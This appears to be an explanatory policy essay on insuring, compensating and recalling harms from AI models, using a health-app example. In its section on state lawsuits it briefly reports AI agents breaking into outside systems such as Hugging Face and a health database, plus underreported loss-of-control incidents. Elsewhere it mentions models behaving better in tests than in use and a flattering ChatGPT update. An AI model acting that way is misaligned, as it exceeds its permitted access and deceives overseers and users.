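To set a price, an insurer must estimate how often claims will come and how large they will be, then charge each customer the average expected loss plus its own costs and profit. It also needs claims to arise independently, so that premiums from the many customers without a claim pay for the few who have one. And it needs customers to stay careful once they are insured. Insurers limit the temptation to be less careful, called moral hazard, by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting, and charging more after a claim.

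AI is a bad fit for insurance. Insurers often judge new risks by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI and found that it failed three and had trouble with five more, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington research institute CSIS. It failed one because of the size of the worst possible loss, and another because insurers know much less than their customers about which models the customers run and how they check them. Past losses don't help much with pricing either, because they vary so widely. Air Canada had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's wrong answer, while Anthropic agreed to pay authors 1.5 billion US dollars over copyright.

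### One flaw in a thousand products

The worst-loss problem comes from many companies using the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 small health-app firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a 600,000-euro injury. If the firms' mistakes are unrelated, the insurer expects about ten claims a year. Now suppose all 1,000 apps run on one model, and there is a 1% chance per year that a flaw in it injures one user of every app. The average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer gets 1,000 claims in about one year out of 100 and none in the others.

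| | 1,000 separate risks | 1,000 firms sharing one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | €6 million | €6 million |
| Ordinary year | 4 to 16 claims | No claims |
| Very bad year | More than 20 claims, about once in 650 years | 1,000 claims, once in 100 years |
| Money the insurer needs to have ready | €12 million | €600 million |
| Premium per firm, before costs and profit | About €6,500 | About €53,500 |

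The premiums include an assumed cost of 8% a year on the money the insurer sets aside for a bad year, because its investors could have used that money elsewhere. In the first case the insurer needs 6 million euros beyond the expected claims, which adds 480 euros to each firm's premium. In the second it needs 594 million, which adds 47,520 euros, and the premium is then more than all the money the software firm has.

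Real models fall between these cases, since a flaw would rarely injure someone at every firm. But even if it injured someone at only 100 of them, the insurer would owe 60 million euros, five times what it had ready in the first case. Insurers usually pass very large losses on to reinsurers, which insure insurers. That works less well here, because a reinsurer that takes on AI policies from many insurers mostly covers more firms that depend on the same few models. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers can't afford to have one AI provider's mistake turn into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

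### What a business can buy in 2026

Most business policies date from before the spread of generative AI and don't mention it. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that general liability insurance might pay if an AI agent built into a physical product injures someone, and that professional cover for technology companies might pay if an agent gives wrong information. The symptom assistant could easily be covered by neither, because it isn't a physical product and technology policies often exclude bodily injury. Trout adds that courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour.

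Insurers have been reducing the ambiguity by excluding AI from their policies. According to CSIS, standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers in January 2026, and more than 60 groups of insurers have filed to adopt AI exclusions. The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, drafted wording that removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the software firm could lose its cover simply because the patient's complaint says the product uses AI. Some insurers only want the option to exclude AI. AIG filed for an exclusion but said it had no plans to use it.

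Bodily injury is one of the better-insured harms for now. CSIS reproduces a chart that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business insurance. Cover was available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in the other 90. Injury and physical damage from faulty AI were among the 13. The job applicant rejected by a biased tool also has some chance of an insurance payout, because insurance against employment claims still covers discrimination by AI hiring tools. The loss to the furniture maker whose purchasing agent ordered the wrong timber would be much harder to insure.

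A small specialist market has grown up beside the exclusions:

| Seller | What the cover is for | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs worse than agreed | Insurer and customer fix a target, such as an error rate, in advance |
| Armilla | Poor performance, invented answers, breaches of regulation | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents | Up to $50 million; the customer must pass an audit against AIUC's own standard, with outside tests every quarter |
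| AXA XL | Poisoned data, breaches of usage rights and of the EU AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |

A $25 million limit is ample for one patient. The condition in the last row is a bigger obstacle because it excludes companies that only use another company's AI service, as the clinics do. A firm should also check that its policy pays injured people, because some of these policies compensate only the business when a model performs badly.

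The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unfounded, since existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right in the long run, but cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and someone injured in 2027 needs the software firm to have been insured that year.

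### What the labs have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to about $300 million for new AI risks, enough to pay 500 claims of $600,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that both companies were considering using investors' money to settle larger lawsuits. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurer that covers only the business that owns it. OpenAI said at the time that it had insurance but no captive, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. A captive adds little protection for injured people, because the money still comes from the lab.

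When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig (2026), *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophe (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its insurance had already failed to cover all of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The settlement is stronger evidence than the warning about catastrophes, because it is an actual loss that insurance didn't fully cover, while companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in such a filing.

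The lab could still pay a judgment to one patient. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage from commercial insurers, so even the maximum would add only modestly to what the largest labs can pay. Trout finds little sign that the major developers are judgment-proof in the ordinary sense, and expects insurance to make more difference at smaller AI companies. In the symptom-assistant case, the software firm is the one short of money.

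### Making small firms able to pay

Lawmakers can require companies to be able to pay for harm before they start doing business. The most familiar method is compulsory insurance. Massachusetts began requiring car owners to carry insurance in 1927, and almost every other American state followed. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for the same duty on AI developers. Car insurers pay for crashes, so they fund an institute that rates car safety, and they want its ratings to be accurate. An auditor hired by a lab has no such reason to be strict. Any such duty depends on insurers being willing to sell the cover. If they all exclude AI, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban on small firms.

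A law could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. This is simple to check on the day a firm opens, but the firm can lose the money before anyone makes a claim, and few companies with 30 staff could set aside 600,000 euros.

With a bond, a third company called a surety guarantees to pay a fixed sum if a firm doesn't meet its obligations. After paying, the surety tries to recover the money from the firm. It therefore examines the firm's finances and record, and charges more or refuses if it finds them unsatisfactory.

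The best evidence on bonds comes from Texas oil and gas. Owners must plug old wells, which can otherwise leak into groundwater. A small company could avoid that cost by going bankrupt and leaving the wells to the state. In the early 2000s Texas began requiring every operator to post a bond or similar security, typically between $25,000 and $250,000 depending on how many wells it ran. Many operators could previously pay a small yearly fee instead. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), by the economist Judson Boomhower, used the change to measure how the chance of escaping through bankruptcy had affected the industry.

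About 6% of producers left the market at once. Most of them were small, and they were more likely than other producers to have poor environmental records. Of the firms that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20%, which produced most of the oil, did not change their production. Environmental results, including those for groundwater, improved sharply. So a fairly small bond removed many of the worst operators with little loss of output, as one would expect if some firms had been profitable only because they could leave others to pay for the damage they caused.

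A bond for health apps might likewise push out firms that skip basic testing, but it would do less for the patient. A bond can roughly match the cost of plugging a well because that cost is certain to come and fairly easy to predict. An injury from a symptom assistant is rare and can be very expensive. A 50,000-euro bond would leave the patient 550,000 euros short, and a surety would be unlikely to guarantee 600,000 euros for a firm that could never repay it. Insurance suits that kind of loss better. At the separate-risk premium in the table above, 1,000 firms could each have 600,000 euros of cover for about 6,500 euros a year.

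### How American nuclear plants share a loss

Nuclear power had the same shortage of cover in the 1950s. Private insurers would not insure the worst accidents, and utilities would not build reactors without insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 broke the deadlock, and Congress has extended it to 2065. It works in four steps, with amounts in force since 2024:

1. The operator's cover pays for everyone. Injured people sue under state law, but the plant's cover extends to anyone who is liable for the accident, including the company that designed the reactor. If the regulator declares the accident an extraordinary one, the defendants also lose the defence that they were careful.
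2. Each plant site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance.
3. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the country's reactors share the rest equally, reactor by reactor. They pay this retrospective premium only after an accident. It can reach about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year.
4. Liability then stops. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a surcharge of 5% that owners may have to add. For anything above that, Congress has promised only to consider what to do.

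Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage. The site's insurers pay the first $500 million. The remaining $4.5 billion, split among 95 reactors, is about $47 million per reactor. At $25 million a year per reactor, the owners finish paying in the second year. A company with one reactor pays about $47 million, and a company with 20 reactors pays about $950 million, even though its own plants had no accident.

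Nobody has yet had to make such a payment. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer. People have therefore had a promise of money for decades, but nobody knows from experience how quickly owners would pay for someone else's accident.

### What a pool of labs would look like

CSIS describes a similar plan from a July 2026 report by insurers, brokers and researchers, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI. Private insurance would pay first, up to about $500 million, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions and then the federal government. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the developer strictly liable for certain defined AI catastrophes, and nobody else liable. The developer would have to carry insurance, and its liability would be capped to keep that insurance affordable,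 though at well above what it could pay itself.

CSIS doubts that the nuclear scheme fits AI well. The United States has about a hundred reactors, in known places and under one regulator. Millions of business processes run on AI models, and one flaw can do damage in thousands of them. This objection is strong against a pool of everyone who uses AI but weaker against a pool of labs, because there are fewer frontier labs than reactors.

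The small number of labs creates a different problem. Suppose five labs share the $4.5 billion remaining from a $5 billion loss. Each pays $900 million, so the lab that caused the harm passes on $3.6 billion to its competitors. A reactor owner passes on an even larger share, but it also loses a plant worth billions in a meltdown, while a lab can retrain its model and continue operating.

Under a better design, proposed on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the other labs would share only the liability that the responsible lab can't pay. If a lab with $2 billion caused a $5 billion loss, it would lose everything, and the four other labs in the pool would owe $750 million each. The labs would then have a reason to watch each other and cooperate on safety, whereas competition now pushes them to hurry. But if the lab at fault had $131 billion, the pool would pay nothing unless the loss exceeded that amount.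 Lawmakers would also have to decide which labs belong to the pool. A foreign lab that publishes its weights could have its model in thousands of products and owe the pool nothing.

The patient with kidney failure would get nothing from any of these pools, because one injury is far too small to trigger them. But the first step of the nuclear scheme could help with ordinary injuries. If the lab's insurance had to cover every company in the chain, the patient would need to prove that the assistant was defective, but not which company caused the defect. The lab would sometimes pay for the software firm's bad fine-tuning, and could recover the money by charging health apps more.

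### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance pays people after an injury, but it can also change how many injuries there are. Insured parties may take less care, a problem called moral hazard, and insurers can work against it, including through safety research. In Trout's account, insurance reduces harm only if the insurers' efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

Insurance is most likely to make companies safer when they were already too careless before they had it. Trout gives several reasons to expect this of frontier labs. The labs are racing for market share. Safety research is expensive, and rivals benefit from it without paying. One lab's disaster would damage the reputation of all of them, but each lab considers only the damage to itself. Their founders may also be overconfident. Trout sees much less room for improvement in small, frequent accidents and in injuries to a product's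 own users, because companies already risk losing customers as well as being held liable. On that view, insuring the lab would mainly reduce the risk of disasters and would do little about wrong answers on medicines.

Cyber insurance has a discouraging record. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions about security and seldom enforced the answers. Insurers also reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance the attackers. Schwarcz and Wolff expect much the same with AI. In a passage that Trout quotes in a reply on LawAI, they write that insurers "are unlikely to price coverage for AI safety risks" in a way that reduces those risks.

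Nuclear insurance has worked better. A single pool insures the plants' liability, so no competitor can win customers by inspecting less. Its engineers visit the plants and share their recommendations. The operators also own a mutual insurer, whose members must belong to an industry body that inspects them. According to Trout, that body once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by showing the utility's board and the regulator its warnings that had been ignored.

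Trout would therefore have the law require a few large labs to buy catastrophe insurance, ideally from one specialised mutual, and would forbid them to meet the requirement with a captive insurer. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues for a mutual that would set standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Trout works for AIUC, a company that sells AI insurance. Supporters of the idea have not shown that inspection would work as well on a model as on a reactor. Engineers can recognise a corroded pipe, but nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model will fail by looking inside it. The insurer would have to depend on tests of the model's behaviour, and a model may behave better in a test than in use. The labs would also be both owners and customers of the mutual, so they might agree on standards that suit all of them.

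The cyber and nuclear cases differ in too many ways for us to tell which feature mattered most. But both support Trout's point about competition, and they suggest that requiring thousands of app makers to buy cheap cover from competing insurers would get patients paid without making the apps much safer.

### The state as the last insurer

Only a government has enough money to cover losses above a certain size. In 1993, after Irish Republican Army bombings in London, the British government backed Pool Re, a reinsurer for terrorism. The United States made a similar arrangement in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In both cases private insurers had been withdrawing, but they kept selling cover once the state backed the largest losses. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar backstop for AI, in a law modelled on the nuclear scheme. CSIS thinks the backstop would cost nothing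 if the optimists about private insurance turned out to be right.

Critics reply that state cover is a subsidy. If taxpayers bear the worst losses, labs and their insurers have less reason to prevent them. The American terrorism scheme is open to this criticism, since insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal promise. CSIS would make the industry pay first. Trout goes further and would have the government charge each developer a premium based on its risk. The premium would work like a tax on danger, and the money could fund safety research. Governments also tend to rescue victims and important companies after a disaster, so a lab that expects a rescue already has free insurance. A premium would at least make it pay for that cover.

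Nobody knows what premium to charge. Private insurers avoid these risks because they have no data on them, and officials have no better data. CSIS accepts this and wants a national database of AI incidents first. A premium set far too low would bring back the subsidy, but even a crude one that rose when a lab failed its safety tests would be better than none.

Investors could supply some of the money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which already exist for hurricanes. Investors earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. The bonds' price would reflect how safe investors think a lab is. But catastrophe bonds need a clear trigger, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and there is no agreed measure of an AI disaster.

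State cover also needs a clear trigger. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack crippled the drug company Merck, whose insurers refused to pay about $1.4 billion, arguing that the attack was an act of war. Merck won in two courts, and the parties settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. Merck could wait more than six years for the money, but an injured person with medical bills usually can't. A law that creates a public backstop for AI would therefore have to specify in advance what kind of failure and size of loss trigger payment, and which official decides.

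## What if one flaw in a model harms thousands of people through different products?

The patient with kidney failure has lost 600,000 euros, enough to justify a lawsuit. Most victims of a shared flaw would lose far less. Suppose the lab's base model approves taking the two medicines together in 1% of its answers, 500 health apps run on it, and 400,000 people a year ask one of them about the combination. About 4,000 people get the dangerous answer, and 3,000 of them take both medicines and fall ill. A hundred suffer kidney failure. The other 2,900 are ill for a few days and lose 800 euros each.

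None of the 2,900 people would sue alone if expert evidence about the model cost 40,000 euros. Together they have lost 2.3 million euros. If one joint case could prove the defect for 300,000 euros, each person's share would be about 100 euros. But they used 500 different apps, and most of them probably think a stomach bug made them ill.

### Class actions

In an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. When the claim is for money, the result binds every member who has not opted out. Federal Rule 23 requires questions common to the whole class, and in a claim for damages those questions must outweigh the individual ones.

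The 3,000 victims share some important questions, such as whether the base model was defective and whether the lab knew. Other questions differ from person to person. For example, some apps may not have passed on the patient's kidney history, and some patients would have taken both medicines anyway because a doctor had prescribed them. A lab would cite *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) against a class action. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement for people exposed to asbestos, partly because they had been exposed to different products, in different ways and for different lengths of time.

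A judge can certify a class for one issue only, such as the defect in the model, and leave the rest to individual trials. That would help the kidney patients but do little for someone with an 800-euro loss, who would still need a trial on what caused the illness.

Class actions work better when a company did the same thing to everyone. Bernard and Hendrix describe one such proposed class action, which a mother and her two children filed in October 2026 over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. But since 2011 the Supreme Court has let companies enforce arbitration clauses that forbid class actions, so users who accepted such a clause in an app's terms of service usually can't join a class against the app maker. They have no such contract with the lab, though the lab may try to invoke the app's terms.

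### Thousands of separate suits before one judge

For serious injuries, American lawyers usually file separate suits and have the courts group them. A panel of federal judges can send all federal cases that share facts to one judge for the pre-trial stage, so the lab hands over its files once for all of them. The judge holds a few sample trials, and both sides use the verdicts to estimate what the remaining cases are worth in a settlement.

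Hilbert counts 10,000 individual injury cases and nearly 800 suits by school districts in the litigation over social media and children. In the first case to reach a jury, jurors found that Meta and Google's YouTube had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". State courts also have procedures for handling similar suits together. A California court is already doing this with many of the private ChatGPT injury suits, and the advocacy group behind them expects four more, filed in October, to join.

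This is probably the best American route for the hundred kidney patients. The lawyers work for a share of the winnings and advertise for clients, so victims who don't know each other end up in the same case. Each patient still has to show that their app ran on the flawed version of the model, and few lawyers will take an 800-euro claim for a third of the proceeds.

### Representative actions in the EU

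The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved bodies such as consumer organisations sue on behalf of consumers. These bodies can ask for an order to stop an illegal practice or for redress, including compensation and repair. They can sue over breaches of listed EU laws, including the product liability rules and the AI Act. The product liability directive also lets someone acting for several injured people bring their claims.

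Countries decide whether people must sign up to be part of a collective lawsuit. In Germany, they have to register. In the Netherlands, residents are included unless they opt out, but people living in other countries must always opt in. Opt-in rules work badly for victims who don't know that an app harmed them, because they have no reason to sign up.

A representative action has two advantages for the 2,900 people. First, a German court can order the company to pay a total sum, which an administrator distributes after checking each person's claim, so nobody needs a separate trial over 800 euros. Second, if a consumer organisation shows that the defendant or a third party holds important evidence, the court can order them to disclose it. A consumer organisation that sued the software firm could therefore seek the lab's logs without suing the lab. By contrast, the product liability directive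 gives claimants a right to evidence only from the companies they are suing.

German law also requires the claims to be essentially alike, so 500 differently built apps could cause much the same trouble there as in an American class action. Consumer organisations have small budgets and usually have to pay the other side's legal costs if they lose.

### What the states want from OpenAI

Public authorities don't need victims to come forward. They can investigate before they sue, and they don't have to prove each person's injury to win a penalty.

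Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Eight more states followed on 14 October with separate suits that share the same lawyers. Texas has also sued both, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. A group of nonprofits sued five AI companies on 12 November. California sued on 16 November over OpenAI's testing of AI agents, after some of them hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

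| Suit | What the plaintiffs ask for | What a harmed person might get |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, surrender of profits, court orders | A share of any damages the state distributes |
| Eight states | Penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT, limits on self-improving models | The same |
| California | $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution, surrender of profits, an end to the alleged public nuisance | Money that the company wrongly took from them |
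| Nonprofits | An order against further frontier development | No money |

The Florida figures come from PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and the California figures come from Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court found 100,000 violations by both of the OpenAI entities that California is suing, the penalty would be $500 million. But the penalties go to public treasuries. Restitution returns what a person paid the company, so someone poisoned because of a chatbot might get back a subscription fee but nothing for the hospital bill.

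The court orders that states are seeking matter more. The eight states want OpenAI to modify ChatGPT and strengthen its protections, and some want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). In September, Florida asked its judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

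States can also get evidence that individuals can't. California served an investigative subpoena before suing OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

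The states have a precedent in Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Those promises bound only Meta. A similar settlement in the AI cases might change ChatGPT without changing the 500 health apps, because the state suits are about OpenAI's own chatbot and tests. An order that covered the underlying model would affect many more products.

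The nonprofits, which include Public Citizen and Heat Initiative, want to go further still. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law, which doesn't allow private plaintiffs to win damages. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks an injunction instead. It quotes the companies' leaders on the risk of catastrophe and lists cases in which AI agents broke into or tried to break into outside systems, including an Australian government health database.

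Under the same law, a private plaintiff must itself have lost money or property. California's highest court has accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting resources to fight a threat to its mission, so the nonprofits may qualify. A state judge seems very unlikely to halt development at five of the most valuable companies in the world under a consumer statute. A narrower order, for independent testing or public incident reports, looks more achievable and might help future victims more, but it would pay nothing to people already harmed.

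### How the US pays for vaccine injuries

A no-fault fund pays injured people without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. The best-known American example covers vaccines. In the 1980s parents sued over severe reactions to the whooping cough vaccine, several makers left the market, and officials feared shortages. Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, and the compensation programme opened two years later.

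It works like this:

1. A tax pays for it. The federal government charges 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so a measles, mumps and rubella shot carries a tax of $2.25. The money goes into a trust fund.
2. The injured person files a petition against the US health secretary in the Court of Federal Claims. The manufacturer is not a party. One of eight special masters, judges who handle only these cases, decides it.
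3. An official table lists injuries and the time within which they must appear. Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, counts if it begins within four hours of a tetanus shot. If the case fits the table, the court presumes that the vaccine was the cause unless the government proves another one. For any other injury, the person has to prove the cause with medical evidence.
4. The fund pays medical costs that insurance doesn't cover, lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. A death brings $250,000. It normally pays the lawyer too, even in a losing case that had a reasonable basis.

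The injury must usually have lasted more than six months, and the person generally has three years from the first symptom to file.

By 2025 people had filed about 29,000 petitions with the US vaccine injury compensation programme. The court had decided about 25,000 of them. A little under half led to payment, totalling more than $5 billion, and the other 13,000 or so were turned away. That is a far better success rate than most people would have in court against a drug company. Roughly 60% of the awards came from settlements in which the government did not concede that the vaccine had caused the injury.

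Congress wanted the US vaccine injury compensation programme to decide claims within 240 days, but they now usually take two to three years. The number of special masters has stayed at eight while the caseload has grown, and the $250,000 limits on awards for death and for pain and suffering have not risen since 1986. In a 2015 study, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom concluded that the programme had largely failed to provide the quick, friendly process Congress had promised. The trust fund holds more than $4 billion, so lack of money doesn't explain the delays.

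The programme also limits lawsuits. An injured person must first claim from the fund. Anyone who rejects the fund's decision, or does not receive one in time, may sue the manufacturer. However, the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the Act bars all claims over a vaccine's design.

A second federal programme, which covers emergency products such as the COVID-19 vaccines, shows how much the details of a compensation scheme matter. It has no court, gives people one year to file and doesn't pay their lawyers. By 2025 it had paid a few dozen of more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 products.

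### A fund for AI injuries

Suppose 20 million people use health assistants and a fund expects 500 valid claims a year, averaging 100,000 euros each. With 10 million euros in annual running costs, the fund would need 60 million euros a year, or 3 euros per user.

A compensation fund could be financed by a charge on each answer a lab sells by API, much like a tax on each dose of a vaccine. This would be easy to collect because there are few labs, but labs often don't know what an answer is for, and a flat charge would make translation firms pay for medical mistakes. Charging health apps would fit the risk better and also cover apps that run on downloaded weights, whose makers never buy answers from the lab. But it would mean finding thousands of small firms, some of them abroad. A sensible compromise would be to charge each health app per user and have the lab collect the money from any app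 it already bills.

A single flaw could empty such a fund. The flaw in the 500 apps would cost 60 million euros for the kidney patients and 2.3 million for the rest, which is more than the fund's income for the year. Vaccine injuries are rare and mostly unrelated to one another, so a steady tax works for them. An AI fund would also need a reserve, or the right to collect more money after a large loss, as the American nuclear pool has.

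The vaccine injury table lists which injuries qualify for compensation, based on studies that compare vaccinated people with others. Nobody has comparable studies for AI, but for some injuries, such as those from drug interactions, the text of the model's answer can serve as evidence instead, because pharmacists already know which medicines are dangerous together and how soon the harm appears. An entry might cover cases where the model approved a combination on a standard list of dangerous interactions and the typical injury followed within 30 days.

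Psychological harm doesn't fit well in a table. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 630,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users. Many of them would have been ill anyway. If the fund presumed that the chatbot was the cause, it would pay for many illnesses that AI didn't cause. Without that presumption, families like the Garcias would have to prove causation against opposing experts, as they would in court. I'd leave these injuries out of the table at first and let people prove their claims individually.

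To prove a claim, the patient would send the saved conversation, the hospital record and evidence of having taken both medicines. The fund would ask the app maker for its log of the conversation, since anyone can fake a screenshot, and would accept the patient's copy if the firm had deleted the log. Nobody would have to show whether the fault lay in the base model, the fine-tuning or the app. For the 2,900 people with small losses, a fixed payment after a simple check would be enough, so the fund shouldn't copy the vaccine programme's six-month rule.

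The claim form should also record the model and its version. A fund that receives 40 similar claims about 12 apps running on one model can then spot a pattern that a single patient can't see.

A compensation fund for AI harm should not copy the American bar on design claims against vaccine makers. People can still sue vaccine makers over bad batches or missing warnings, but nearly every claim against an AI lab is about how it trained or designed the model, so the same bar would end almost all of them. It would be better to let people choose between the fund and a lawsuit, or to let the fund pay first and then take over the person's claim. Having paid hundreds of similar claims, the fund could afford the experts needed to sue the company at fault and recover the money.

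Both options weaken the usual reason companies support such funds, which is protection from lawsuits. A lab that has to pay the levy and can still be sued has little reason to support it.

### Existing proposals and the EU's opening

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a compensation fund to supplement compulsory insurance for robots. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposed "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on the schemes that protect savers when a bank fails. Industry would pay for all or part of these schemes, which would compensate people whose lawsuits have little chance because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or because suing is too expensive or complex. Ordinary liability would still apply.

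The cost condition fits the 2,900 well. The comparison with banks is weaker, because account records show what a saver lost and the guarantee scheme has nothing to investigate. An injury fund spends most of its effort deciding what caused the harm, and those decisions cause most of the delay in the vaccine programme.

Article 8(5) of the EU's new product liability directive allows such schemes. If victims get nothing because nobody can be held liable, or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, a country may compensate them through an existing or new scheme for a particular sector, "preferably not funded by public revenue". The symptom-assistant patient would qualify if the software firm had gone bankrupt and the lab had shown that its model was sound.

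The article describes a last resort, so it doesn't cover someone who lost 800 euros and could sue a solvent company, even if suing would be pointless. A country that wanted a fund to pay victims before any lawsuit would have to rely on its own law. It couldn't take away victims' right to sue in exchange, because Article 15 forbids national law from limiting companies' liability under the directive. But the directive lets anyone who has taken over an injured person's rights bring the claim, so a fund that took over victims' rights could sue the company after paying them.

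### Repairing the shared model

None of these payments would stop the model from giving the same answer to the next person. If the error is in the base model, one correction by the lab could protect the users of hundreds of apps. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users to a dangerous degree, and withdrew it within days, faster than a car maker could recall a faulty part.

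A change to the model can also break products that were working. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 in 2023 and found that the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around the code. Software that ran the answers directly would have failed when it switched to the newer version. In the health example, a lab might make its model refuse every question about the two medicines. That would make the symptom assistants safer, but a hospital pharmacist's tool that needs to discuss those medicines would stop working.

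For this reason many firms choose a fixed version of a model, which also keeps the flaw. How far a repair travels depends on how each app gets its model:

| How the app gets the model | What a repair by the lab does | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| API, newest version | Reaches the app at once | The firm has to check that nothing broke |
| API, fixed version | Nothing until the firm switches or the lab retires the old version | The firm has to test and switch |
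| Fine-tuned through the lab | Nothing, because the fine-tuned copy is separate | The firm has to repeat its fine-tuning, which may undo the repair |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing unless the firm downloads the new version | Every holder has to act |

So the lab has to tell its customers, and American law gives it some reason to. Under the newer *Restatement (Third)*, a seller that learns of a serious danger after the sale may have to warn customers if it can identify them, they probably don't know of the danger, and a warning would let them act. An API lab has a billing address for every customer, so it would struggle to argue that it couldn't reach them. Under the same text, a seller has no duty to recall a product unless a government order requires it or the seller has already begun a recall, which it must then handle with reasonable care. Not every state follows these rules.

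In the EU, the lab must keep updating the documentation it gives to firms that build on its model, including on the model's limits, but the rule sets no deadline for urgent warnings. Once the AI Act's postponed high-risk rules begin, makers of high-risk systems will have to correct, withdraw or recall any system that breaks the Act and inform those who sell and use it. Medical device law already imposes similar duties. Both sets of rules apply to the maker of the finished product, here the software firm, which must still persuade the lab to fix the model.

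The European Commission can act against the lab itself. Since August 2026, the AI Act has given it the power to require a lab to reduce a serious systemic risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", which fairly describes one flaw in 500 apps. It is uncertain whether 3,000 illnesses would be enough, because the Act limits the term to risks that come from the most capable models and significantly affect the EU market.

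No American agency has a comparable power over general-purpose models. The Food and Drug Administration can order the recall of a dangerous medical device, and the car safety regulator accepts software updates as recalls. Tesla repaired about two million cars that way after a recall in December 2023. A symptom assistant might count as a medical device. If so, the Food and Drug Administration could force the software firm to act, along with perhaps 40 other firms whose apps also counted. For everything else built on the model, someone would have to win a court order, as the states are trying to do.

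Under the EU directive, a recall can count against a company when courts decide whether its product was defective, but releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective. A lab that fixes its model without announcing the fault is therefore in a safer legal position than one that announces it. American evidence rules generally stop claimants from using a later repair to prove a defect, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. An unannounced repair protects future patients just as well, but the 3,000 people who have already fallen ill would never learn why. A duty to notify should therefore include the people who received the dangerous answer, whom the apps can often still identify from their logs.

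## Which liability rules should, in theory, make a lab invest in alignment?

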